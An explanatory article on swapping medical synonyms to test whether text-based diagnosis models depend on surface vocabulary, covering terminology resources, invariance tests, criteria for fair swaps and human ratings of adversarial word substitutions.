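# Swapping medical terms to test whether a diagnosis model relies on surface vocabulary

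## Diagnosis from text, medical synonyms and the idea of a swap test

A text-based diagnosis model is a program that takes a written description of a patient and returns a disease, or a list of possible diseases with a probability for each. The description may be a doctor's admission note, a few typed lines about symptoms or an exam-style case. Most of the things such a text mentions have several names, and the choice of name should not affect the diagnosis. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. To test whether wording affects a model's answer, researchers replace a medical expression with another that should leave the correct diagnosis unchanged (a *term swap*) and compare the two answers. If the answer changes when both terms name the same thing, the model relies on vocabulary.

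### From a patient description to a diagnosis

The smaller models in this field are text classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. Many build on BERT, a language model that *BERT* (2018) introduced together with the method of pretraining and then fine-tuning.

Before either stage, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words if the model's vocabulary contains them and fragments if it doesn't. Standard BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, which an algorithm selected to represent general English text compactly. The tokenizer often splits medical words. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) lists some common ones: "diabetes" and "insulin" stay whole, "hypertension" becomes "hyper" and "tension", and "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, becomes "na", "lo",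 "xon" and "e". A vocabulary of the same size built from biomedical articles shared only 52% of its entries with BERT's, according to *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022).

It is less clear how much the bad cuts matter. Gu and colleagues argued that they waste a model's capacity, and trained PubMedBERT with a purely biomedical vocabulary to avoid them. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) compared two models with the same pretraining and very different tokenizers, and concluded that bad cuts do little harm. Either way, "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" enter the network as different strings of tokens, and the model has to learn that they mean the same condition.

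It can do so in pretraining. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers called the encoder (12 layers in the basic BERT). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others, so "discharge" in a sentence about a wound ends up with a different vector from "discharge" in a sentence about leaving hospital. Pretraining hides some of the tokens in a very large body of text and adjusts the network until it predicts them well, which requires no labels. BERT selects 15% of tokens for prediction and masks most of those. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so a model can learn to treat two names alike without a dictionary.

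Words that are not synonyms can also have similar surroundings. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" (high and low blood pressure), for example, occur in much the same sentences. *Synonym extraction and abbreviation expansion with ensembles of semantic spaces* (Henriksson, Moen and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about older and simpler word vectors, which cannot readily separate synonymy from other relations. The paper's best combination recovered 47% of known synonyms within lists of ten candidates.

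Fine-tuning then turns the encoder into a diagnosis model. Developers add one small layer on top and train the whole network on cases with known diagnoses. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the standard formula:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{h}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, used as a summary of the whole text, and $W$ is a table of weights with one row per diagnosis. Multiplying them gives each diagnosis a score. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training raises the probability of the correct label. When a patient can have several diagnoses at once, designers usually give each diagnosis its own yes-or-no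 probability instead.

This procedure rewards the model for treating two names alike only if the labelled cases contain both. Suppose that every training case of heart failure contains the word "dyspnoea" and none contains "breathlessness". The model can then score perfectly on those cases by using "dyspnoea" as a *lexical cue*, raising the probability of heart failure whenever the word's fragments appear. The training score will not show whether pretraining taught the encoder that the two expressions are related.

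Prompting a large language model with a case works differently. The user writes an instruction and the patient description, and the model generates an answer token by token, without any change to its weights. Since the answer is free text, someone has to map "most likely acute pancreatitis" onto a label before scoring it. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) describes prompting as highly sensitive to the phrasing of the instruction, so a swap experiment has to hold the instruction fixed while the medical term changes.

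*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat the larger GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted, on four general benchmarks with fixed labels, including film reviews and news topics. The encoders also cost less and responded faster. Both large models have since had stronger successors, and none of the four tasks was medical. For term swaps, it matters more how a system learned the names of diseases. A fine-tuned classifier may have learned to link words to diseases from a few thousand cases at one hospital, while a large language model has usually been trained on textbooks, forums and patient leaflets that use many names for the same disease. A result for one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other.

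### Why one condition has many names

Much clinical vocabulary comes from Greek and Latin and has plain English equivalents, such as "kidney" for "renal" and "shortness of breath" for "dyspnoea". Drugs have both generic and brand names. Clinicians also abbreviate, often ad hoc, and Henriksson and colleagues note that these habits differ between specialties. The same abbreviation can also have several meanings. Henriksson and colleagues cite a study of abbreviations from one large medical database, which found that 81% of those occurring in biomedical text were ambiguous.

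Patients who don't know a medical term describe what it refers to in their own words. *Am I eligible?* (2025) compared two versions of the same patient descriptions, one in medical language and one in the patient's language. The patient versions were longer (116 words on average, against 98) but contained fewer recognised medical terms (21 against 25).

Several organisations maintain databases of these names, called terminology resources. One of them, SNOMED CT, which all NHS healthcare providers in England must use, has three components, as NHS England's *Clinical coding* (2023) explains. A *concept* is a clinical meaning with a number, such as 22298006 for myocardial infarction. *Descriptions* are the names for a concept. *Relationships* connect concepts. For example, bacterial pneumonia "is a" kind of both infective pneumonia and bacterial lower respiratory infection.

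SNOMED International's *Synonym*, a page of the editorial guide, lists six US English names for concept 22298006, including "cardiac infarction", "heart attack" and "MI - myocardial infarction". Under the same guidance, editors should retire a name that is more general than its concept, such as "joint injury" under "sprain". A researcher can therefore find synonyms among a concept's other names, and broader terms by following an "is a" link to the parent concept.

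The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges SNOMED CT with many other vocabularies and gives all names with the same meaning a shared identifier. The NLM's *The Metathesaurus* shows the entry for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, which includes "AF" from one source and "AFib" from another. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). That is roughly five names per concept across all languages.

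The National Library of Medicine's RxNorm covers drugs on the US market. It groups the many ways pharmacies and databases write the same drug, such as a 250 mg naproxen tablet, into one concept. According to the library's *RxNorm Overview*, a branded tablet such as Tylenol is a separate concept, linked to the generic acetaminophen tablet by a "tradename" relationship. Swapping a brand name for a generic one therefore moves between two linked concepts, whereas "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are two names for the same concept.

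### What a high test score can hide

It was clear well before neural classifiers that a system could make errors when it lacked one of a disease's names. In spring 2007, 44 teams entered a public challenge to assign radiology reports codes from ICD-9-CM, a classification of diseases that US hospitals then used for billing. The task is close to diagnosis from text, with 45 possible labels. In *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, Farkas and Szarvas (2008) turned the official coding guide into rules. A report received the code for pulmonary collapse if it contained "pulmonary collapse", "atelectasis", "collapse of lung" or "middle lobe syndrome", and none of a few excluded phrases. They added rules that removed redundant codes, such as the code for coughing when a report already had the code for pneumonia.

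That system reached an F score of 84.85% on the test reports. The F score combines precision, the share of assigned codes that are correct, with recall, the share of correct codes that the system assigned. The researchers extended the synonym lists of a similar system by hand, and it reached slightly over 89%, which they reported as a 30% reduction in error. The guide lacked rare expressions, the hospital's local habits and abbreviations such as "uti" for urinary tract infection.

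Farkas and Szarvas then automated the search. They trained a simple learning algorithm to predict which codes the rules would miss, and took the missing names from what it learned. This extended the rules for 10 of the 45 codes. About 85% of the additions were synonyms and the rest were abbreviations. The extended rules scored 88.92%, compared with 86.69% for a purely statistical classifier that used no rules from the guide. Their explanation, which is directly relevant to later models, is that a trained system learns a medical term only from labelled examples and usually discards the rare ones.

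In a rule-based system, anyone can open the list and see that "uti" is missing. A fine-tuned encoder has hundreds of millions of weights instead of a list, and its developers judge it mostly by its score on a *held-out test set*, a group of examples from the same source as the training data that they kept out of training. Such a test detects a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it is much worse at detecting dependence on wording. The same doctors wrote the test notes, with the same templates and abbreviations, so a lexical cue that worked in training still works. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument that held-out data often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score can overstate real-world performance, and that a single figure gives little idea of where a model fails. The synonym gain of 2008 has the same limit,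 because it counted only names that occurred in the challenge's own reports.

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GatorTron, an encoder with 345 million weights pretrained on clinical text, to label passages from medical notes as stigmatising, privileging or neutral towards the patient. On an F scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.96 on held-out delivery notes from a New York hospital system but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The Boston texts came from other specialties and were a different type of document, and a word that is neutral in one specialty can be disparaging in another. Any of these differences could explain the drop. Isolating the effect of wording requires changing the wording and keeping everything else the same.

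### Changing the input on purpose

Software engineers have long tested programs by feeding them chosen inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues brought this *behavioural testing* to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that has three types of test. The simplest is a set of short examples with known answers. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline should not make a model rate the complaint as more positive. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not alter the output, and counts the cases in which the output changes anyway. Because an invariance test compares the model's answers before and after the change, it needs no correct labels.

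One of their invariance tests already used synonym swaps, outside medicine. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing, and both were about 91% accurate. Replacing words with synonyms changed 13.1% of BERT's answers and 12.7% of RoBERTa's. In one failure, the only edit was from "organized" to "organised".

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, carried behavioural testing over to clinical prediction. They took three encoders with the same architecture and different pretraining, and fine-tuned all three on the same hospital admission notes to predict the patient's diagnoses and risk of dying in hospital. By the usual measure the models were nearly interchangeable. That measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who does not;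 50% is guessing. For diagnoses the three scored 82.81%, 83.54% and 83.75%.

The researchers then rewrote the age, gender or ethnicity in all 9,829 test notes, left the rest of each note unchanged, and compared the predictions. CORe's estimate of the risk of death rose and fell with the patient's age, much as the death rate did in the training data. BioBERT's estimate did not change with age until the age in the note was over 90. PubMedBERT, which had the best scores, was also the most sensitive to mentions of gender and ethnicity. All three models gave a higher probability of irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they had learned separate associations for separate number tokens.

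Some of these effects are small. PubMedBERT's average predicted risk of death stayed between 0.326 and 0.335 whether every patient was described as female, male or transgender, though predictions for individual patients may have shifted more. The important result for term swaps is that three models with nearly equal scores each used the text differently.

van Aken and colleagues did not test synonyms, and their edits have a drawback that they acknowledge. Age is a genuine risk factor, so a changed prediction may be a mistake or good medicine, and the test cannot sort the one from the other. A term swap avoids this, provided that the two expressions really are equivalent. "Epigastric pain" and "pain in the upper abdomen" are close, but the second is a little less precise, and a model could have a reason to respond to the difference. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are a safer pair.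 Here is a case adapted from the illustration in van Aken and colleagues, before and after a swap:

> A 58-year-old man who had a heart attack last year presents with stomach pain and shortness of breath.

> A 58-year-old man who had a myocardial infarction last year presents with stomach pain and shortness of breath.

The patient, his history and his symptoms are the same in both. Does the model give him the same diagnosis?

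## When two medical expressions mean the same

If a model changes its diagnosis when "myocardial infarction" replaces "heart attack", the change is an error only because both terms name the same condition. Most pairs match less exactly, since researchers use "synonym" for several relations between expressions, and in some of them a swap can change the correct diagnosis. When a swap alters the medical content of a text, a good model should react to it, but an invariance test will count that reaction as an error.

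### Relations that pass for synonymy

Schumacher and Dredze (2019), in *Learning unsupervised contextual representations for medical synonym discovery*, call two mentions of a disorder synonymous if both refer to the same medical concept. By that definition "stroke" and "cerebrovascular accident" are synonyms, although they have no word in common. "Dilated RA" and "dilated RV" are not, although they differ by one letter, because RA is the right atrium of the heart and RV the right ventricle. Lists of medical synonyms often contain other relations too:

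| Relation | Example of a swap | Must the correct diagnosis stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact synonym | "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack" | Yes |
| Spelling variant | "oesophagitis" to "esophagitis" | Yes |
| Abbreviation | "rheumatoid arthritis" to "RA" | Yes, if the context rules out other expansions |
| Lay term | "dyspnoea" to "breathlessness" | Yes, if the everyday word is as specific |
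| Broader term | "epigastric pain" to "upper abdominal pain" | No, because the lost detail may separate two diagnoses |
| Different concept of the same type | "dilated right atrium" to "dilated right ventricle" | No, though it may do so by luck |

A spelling variant usually means the same as the original term. *SurfCon* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for finding synonyms in hospital data, counts even the misspelling "viatmin c" as a useful variant of "vitamin C", and few readers would misunderstand it. But one wrong letter turns "ileum", the last part of the small intestine, into "ilium", a hip bone.

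The direction of the swap matters with abbreviations. "RA" means the right atrium in a heart scan report and rheumatoid arthritis in a note about swollen joints. Shortening "rheumatoid arthritis" to "RA" keeps the meaning fairly clear if the same note describes stiff fingers every morning, but makes it ambiguous in a one-line medical history. Expanding "RA" requires the researcher to choose a meaning, and a wrong choice makes the note describe a different disease.

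Lay terms vary a lot in how much of the medical term's meaning they keep. "Breathlessness" is about as specific as "dyspnoea", but "dizziness" is much vaguer than "vertigo", since patients use it for a spinning sensation, for feeling about to faint and for being unsteady on their feet. Spinning suggests an inner ear problem, whereas near-fainting suggests a heart problem or low blood pressure. Replacing "vertigo" with "dizziness" therefore removes a diagnostic clue, and the reverse swap adds one that wasn't in the original text. "Heart attack" is a milder case, because some people say it when they mean a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. Swapping it with "myocardial infarction" is safe in a cardiologist's note and a little less safe in a patient's own account.

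Terms that differ in general can also mean the same thing in context. "Diabetes" is broader than "diabetes type 2", but Schumacher and Dredze point out that the two can refer to the same concept in a particular note, for instance when the doctor has already named the type. In another note, they can refer to different types. Whether two expressions are interchangeable therefore depends on the text, so no list of pairs can settle it completely.

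### Same concept, same evidence, same label

Studies of term swaps need the correct answer to stay put, and they tend to argue for this by pointing out that the two expressions mean the same. These are separate conditions. Two expressions name the *same concept* if they refer to the same clinical thing. They are the *same evidence* if a well-informed reader would give every diagnosis the same probability after reading either one:

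$$P(d \mid t, r) = P(d \mid t', r) \quad \text{for every diagnosis } d$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the two expressions and $r$ is the rest of the text. Swapping $t$ for $t'$ preserves the *label* if the most probable diagnosis stays the same, even if its probability changes.

"Epigastric" is a narrower term than "upper abdomen". The epigastric region is the middle of the upper abdomen, just below the breastbone, and the upper abdomen also includes the areas to its left and right. Pain from an inflamed pancreas is typically epigastric, while pain from an inflamed gallbladder is more often on the right. In an invented example, 100 patients have upper abdominal pain, 40 from an inflamed pancreas and 60 from an inflamed gallbladder. The pain is epigastric in 32 of the pancreas patients and 12 of the gallbladder patients. If a patient's pain is described as epigastric, the probability of pancreatitis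 is 32/44, or 73%. If it is described only as upper abdominal, the probability is 40%, and an inflamed gallbladder is more likely. A model should therefore change its answer when "upper abdomen" replaces "epigastric" in this example.

If the text also includes a blood test with ten times the normal level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, both versions point clearly to pancreatitis. The two expressions still mean different things, but the label no longer depends on which one the doctor wrote. A broader term can therefore be a fair replacement in some cases and not in others. Fairness also depends on how specific the labels are. Replacing "type 2 diabetes" with "diabetes" leaves the correct label unchanged if the classifier has a single label for diabetes, but removes the answer from the text if it has a separate label for each type.

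Reusing the original labels can make a model's score on swapped texts misleading. Editing a note does not change the patient's recorded diagnosis, so the researcher copies the old label onto the new text, even if the text no longer supports it. In the invented example, the label "pancreatitis" is still true of the patient, but the edited note now favours a gallbladder diagnosis.

The same distinctions arise in work on general English. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl". The change is unlikely to affect whether a film review is positive. But it matters when the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, because "a kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe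 the opposite case, in which the correct label changes although the meaning stays the same. Their example is replacing "why" with "wherefore" when a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English. This second problem should not arise in diagnosis, because a disease does not depend on the doctor's choice of words.

### Ways of checking that a swap is fair

The easiest check is to look up both expressions in a terminology resource and accept the swap if they share a concept identifier. Wang and colleagues use this rule, with UMLS identifiers, to define synonyms for training and testing. Under this rule, "vitamin c" and "ascorbic acid" are synonyms, but the similar-looking "hemostatic" (stopping bleeding) and "homeostasis" (the body's stable internal state) are not.

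Lookup rejects some fair swaps because databases lack many of the misspellings, lay terms and local abbreviations that occur in real notes. It also accepts some unfair ones, because databases assign identifiers to names regardless of how a sentence uses them. "Stroke" is a name for a cerebrovascular accident, but Schumacher and Dredze note that a doctor may also write it for heat stroke, and that the surrounding text or the patient's age may determine which is meant. Some groupings are debatable even without context. Wang and colleagues give "Alzheimer's disease" and "senile dementia" as names for one disease, but people also use "senile dementia" for other dementias of old age. If a model has to tell Alzheimer's from vascular dementia, the swap could remove the answer from the text. Replacements taken from SNOMED CT parent concepts are broader than the original terms by design.

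Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often ignoring context leads to the wrong synonym in general English. They examined 26,600 word replacements by a program that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. About 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to another sense. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". An automatic tool decided which sense each original word had, so the percentages are rough. Medical terms probably have fewer senses than everyday verbs, but abbreviations may well have more.

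A second approach needs no dictionary. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the researcher measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and the swap passes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. But sentences about the same topic get similar vectors even when they contradict each other. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, a benchmark of reworded exam cases, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as similar.

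A similarity threshold can't reliably separate paraphrases from opposites, because opposites often score higher. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. The negation scored closer to the headline in eight of nine embedding models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth. Similarity scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in only 77% of cases. Chiang and Lee found that swapping in antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as swapping in synonyms did. Similarity is still useful as a coarse filter. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based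 Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that people were much more likely to accept a replacement when its similarity score was high.

*Two-way entailment* is a stricter test, and it deals directly with negation. An entailment model reads two texts and gives three probabilities: that the first implies the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. If the texts mean the same, each should imply the other. Write $e(x \to x')$ for the probability that the original text $x$ implies the edited text $x'$, and $c(x \to x')$ for the probability of contradiction. Alkaeed and colleagues accept an edit if

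$$e(x \to x') \ge \tau_e, \quad e(x' \to x) \ge \tau_e, \quad c(x \to x') < \tau_c, \quad c(x' \to x) < \tau_c$$

They set $\tau_e$ to 0.85. Since the three probabilities add up to one, contradiction can be at most 0.15 when entailment meets this threshold, so the conditions on $c$ matter only if $\tau_c$ is 0.15 or lower. The test relies mainly on requiring entailment in both directions. "Epigastric pain" implies "upper abdominal pain", so a one-way test would accept the broader term as a replacement. The reverse implication fails, so the two-way test should reject the swap.

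The test is only as good as the entailment model. If the model has not learned that two rare names refer to the same disease, it will return "neither", and the researcher will discard a valid swap. In a long case, changing one word leaves nearly all the text the same, and because the unchanged text implies itself, the model may miss a real difference. Alkaeed and colleagues use three entailment models and require two to agree, but only one was trained on medical data, so the two general models can outvote it.

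A large language model can also act as the judge. Alkaeed and colleagues give two of them the original and the edited question, and tell them to answer "no" if the edit changes the diagnosis, drugs, symptoms, findings or clinical context, including severity, side of the body and negation. These instructions let researchers specify exactly what must not change. The method is somewhat circular, though, because the judge has to be good at recognising medical equivalence, which is much of what a swap test measures. If the judge and the tested model have learned the same mistaken equivalence, the judge will approve an unfair swap and the model will pass the test.

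Of the checks, a clinician's review most directly tests whether two expressions mean the same. Of the 1,776 edits that passed the entailment test, the language model judges rejected 23, and a clinician then reinstated 8, leaving 15 rejected. The clinician had rejected the same number in a separate, blinded reading of all 1,776. This is reassuring about the edits that survived, but a review by one clinician can't show how often two would agree. The pass rate is also high partly because the program that wrote the edits was instructed to leave every clinical fact unchanged. The review did not include the 224 edits that failed the entailment test, so nobody knows how many of those kept the original meaning.

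### How people rated automatic synonym swaps

Human review also has a weakness, because reviewers' answers depend heavily on the question they are asked. The best evidence comes from general English and from TextFooler, the program that Jin and colleagues introduced. TextFooler is an *adversarial attack*, which searches for small edits that make a classifier give a wrong answer. It deletes each word in turn to find those that affect the classifier most, then replaces them with words that have similar vectors until the classifier's answer changes. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited sentence must meet a minimum similarity to the original.

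Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to compare 100 edited sentences with their originals for each of two tasks. The judges marked each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for the implication task. When people classified the sentences, they gave the edited version the same label as the original in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for the implication task. Most of the swaps therefore seem to preserve the meaning.

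Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning. They chose this question because, they argued, people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, whatever the sentences mean. Ten judges rated each pair from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older program, Genetic Attack, averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers had proposed. The two studies also differed in some of their texts and in the classifiers they attacked, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

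Later papers sometimes misreport these results. For example, Morris and colleagues report that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors, but Alkaeed and colleagues cite 38% as the share that changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues give average ratings for meaning, not a share of failures.

Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate single word replacements from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above "somewhat agree" when people saw them in context. For the program that uses WordNet, the share was 21% when people saw just the two words and 13% when they also saw the surrounding text. One would expect this drop if many of the program's synonyms match the wrong sense of the original word.

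An attack usually replaces several words, and all of them have to be fair. If a share $q$ of single replacements is fair and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that replace $i$ words, then the share of fair attacks is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

If $q$ is 0.24, an attack that replaces three words has a 1.4% chance that all three replacements are fair. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They acknowledge that the formula wrongly treats the replacements in a text as independent. The result also depends on the cutoff chosen on the rating scale. The same arithmetic applies to medical texts. If 95% of a researcher's term swaps are fair and each note contains ten independent swaps, only about 60% of the notes will have all ten swaps fair.

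These edits preserve a text's label better than its meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews edited by nine attacks. Across all nine, people gave the wrong positive or negative label to 28% of the edited texts and 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. People labeled TextFooler's versions correctly 85.9% of the time, close to the 88.8% for unedited reviews, but rated how well they preserved meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. A study that checks only labels can therefore miss a large loss of meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) measured "semantic similarity" only by whether the sentiment rating stayed the same, and reported 85% for original texts and 71% for those it had built to expose weaknesses. These figures are useful evidence about labels, but they don't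 establish that the swapped words meant the same.

None of these percentages carries over directly to medical term swaps. An attack tries many candidates and keeps the ones that change the classifier's answer, which favours replacements that change the text's meaning. A researcher who fixes the replacements in advance avoids that selection. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker, the average rating for film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the share of attacks that fooled BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of BERT's apparent sensitivity to synonyms had come from words that weren't synonyms, although part of the drop comes from having fewer words to choose from. Hauser and colleagues also object that such strict thresholds exclude replacements that people accept.

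## Designing and scoring a swap test

To turn a list of fair pairs into a test, researchers have to decide which terms to swap, in how many places and in which texts, and how to count the answers that change. These choices can determine whether a model looks stable or fragile.

### Choosing the terms and their replacements

Which terms can be swapped depends on what the model predicts. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that labels research articles by type, such as case report or randomised trial. They swapped only terms from six groups of UMLS concepts, including drugs, anatomy and disorders. The disease under study shouldn't affect whether an article describes a randomised trial, so they could use replacements that weren't synonyms. For example, "colorectal cancer"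 becomes "large intestine cancer" in the mild version and an advanced bladder cancer in a more severe one. Only the mild version is fair in a diagnosis test, because disorders and anatomy are evidence for the diagnosis.

Some studies swap only one kind of term. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (Sadi, Khan and Saber, 2024) trained classifiers on DDXPlus, a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, and looked for alternatives only to its 160 or so anatomical terms. It left words such as "mouth" and "nose" alone because they are already in general use. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) swapped only drug names, in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Results like these don't extend to other vocabulary, because a model that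 handles new names for body parts may still fail on new names for symptoms.

A term list can need a lot of cleaning, as drug names show. Gallifant and colleagues started with 2,271 generic names linked to 6,961 brand names in RxNorm. They removed brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Physicians then found that many of the remaining swaps failed because the "drug" also occurs naturally in the body or in food, as insulin, calcium and caffeine do. For example, a brand name can't replace "calcium" in a blood test result. After several rounds of review, 525 pairs remained.

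Replacements usually come from a terminology resource, but a program that queries one may also return terms that aren't synonyms. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, tested models that find the names of diseases and chemicals in research abstracts. Their program replaced each name with the most similar or related term in UMLS, so "arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder" and "morphine" became "morphine sulfate". Both swaps are harmless when the model only has to label the words as a disease or a chemical. In a diagnosis test, the first would change the evidence, because not every irregular heartbeat comes from a conduction disorder.

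UMLS also contains errors. Human editors group its names into concepts with the help of software that compares spellings, and *UBERT* (Wijesiriwardene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as error-prone. Comparing spellings doesn't help match pairs such as "stroke" and "cerebrovascular accident", which are the most informative for a swap test.

Software can also choose replacements by finding words that appear in similar contexts. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) used this method on four clinical datasets in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*. One "synonym" changed "able to tolerate procedure" to "able to tolerate therapy". The researchers had to read the edited texts, correct labels that no longer fitted and discard texts that no longer made sense. This took so long that they stopped at 200 texts per dataset for each type of edit that could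 change the meaning.

A replacement term's familiarity to the model can matter as much as its meaning. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied models that find answers to questions in a passage. They renamed the person, organisation or place that was the answer, using names from the same test set, names from public databases, or random letters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, BERT scored 73.4% with the original names, 59.0% with names from the test set, 50.4% with database names and 25.4% with random letters. On SQuAD, another question set, the scores in the same order were 81.2%, 78.7%, 78.8% and 76.9%. A medical test can use the same design by comparing synonyms that occur elsewhere in the training data with synonyms that don't, although renaming a person isn't a synonym swap.

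### Applying the swaps

If a case mentions epigastric pain three times and the researcher changes only one mention, the model can still use the other two, so an unchanged answer shows very little about whether it relies on the term. After a partial swap, the text may also seem to describe two different pains, "epigastric pain" and "pain in the upper abdomen". For these reasons, Yan and colleagues changed every mention of a name in the passage, the question and the correct answer.

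Partial swaps are more useful when run at several percentages. Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms in each article. When they replaced 30% with synonyms, the models they compared were hard to tell apart, and the differences became clear only at 50% and above. A researcher who stopped at 30% could have concluded that the training method made no difference. These percentages count terms of all kinds together, so they don't show which term the model relied on. Finding that out requires swapping one concept at a time, which means running the model many more times.

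The share of texts that contain a swap also affects the result. A text with no eligible term stays the same, so its answer should too. If 40% of the texts contain an eligible term and the model changes its answer on 10% of those, the rate over the whole test set is 4%. Gallifant and colleagues avoided this dilution by keeping only questions with a usable swap, which left 378 of 1,271 in MedQA and 348 of 4,180 in MedMCQA. The score before the swap has to come from the same subset, because questions about drugs may be easier or harder than the rest.

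When the swaps are in the training data, choosing what share of the texts to change is a trade-off, because the model also has to keep learning from the original terms. Sadi and colleagues diversified terms in 15% of their training texts. Ming and colleagues tried 30%, 50% and 100%, but they replaced each term with a marker for its category, such as "disorder", instead of a synonym. F1 averaged over the labels was 0.678, 0.675 and 0.654 on the original test articles, and 0.604, 0.604 and 0.586 on the most heavily edited ones. Changing every training text gave the lowest score on both tests. A marker removes more information than a synonym does, so the best share for synonyms could well be higher.

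Many terms have several possible replacements, and the choice between them determines what the test measures:

- *A random replacement*, averaged over several draws, estimates the effect of a typical change of wording. Yan and colleagues averaged five draws.
- *The most common replacement* estimates the effect of the wording that the model is most likely to meet in use. Gallifant and colleagues did something similar when a physician picked one brand name for each generic drug.
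- *The most harmful replacement* shows how badly the model can do on any of the names tried.

*What's in a Name?* (2020) tested BERT models on general English by replacing names of companies, people and countries, with up to 50 random replacements per text. The scores varied widely depending on which replacement the researchers kept for each text. When the task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, the F1 score was 84.8% with the original names. With new company names, it was 79.9% using the worst replacement for each text and 90.0% using the best. When the task was to work out which expressions in a document refer to the same person, the worst and best replacements gave scores of 60.9% and 87.9%.

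The worst-case result can only get worse as more variants are tested. If a model has a 1% chance of changing its answer on each variant, independently, the chance of at least one change over 50 variants is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of variants tested. As with adversarial attacks, searching for the most harmful replacement also tends to pick out unfair ones, so the search should cover only replacements that a clinician has already approved.

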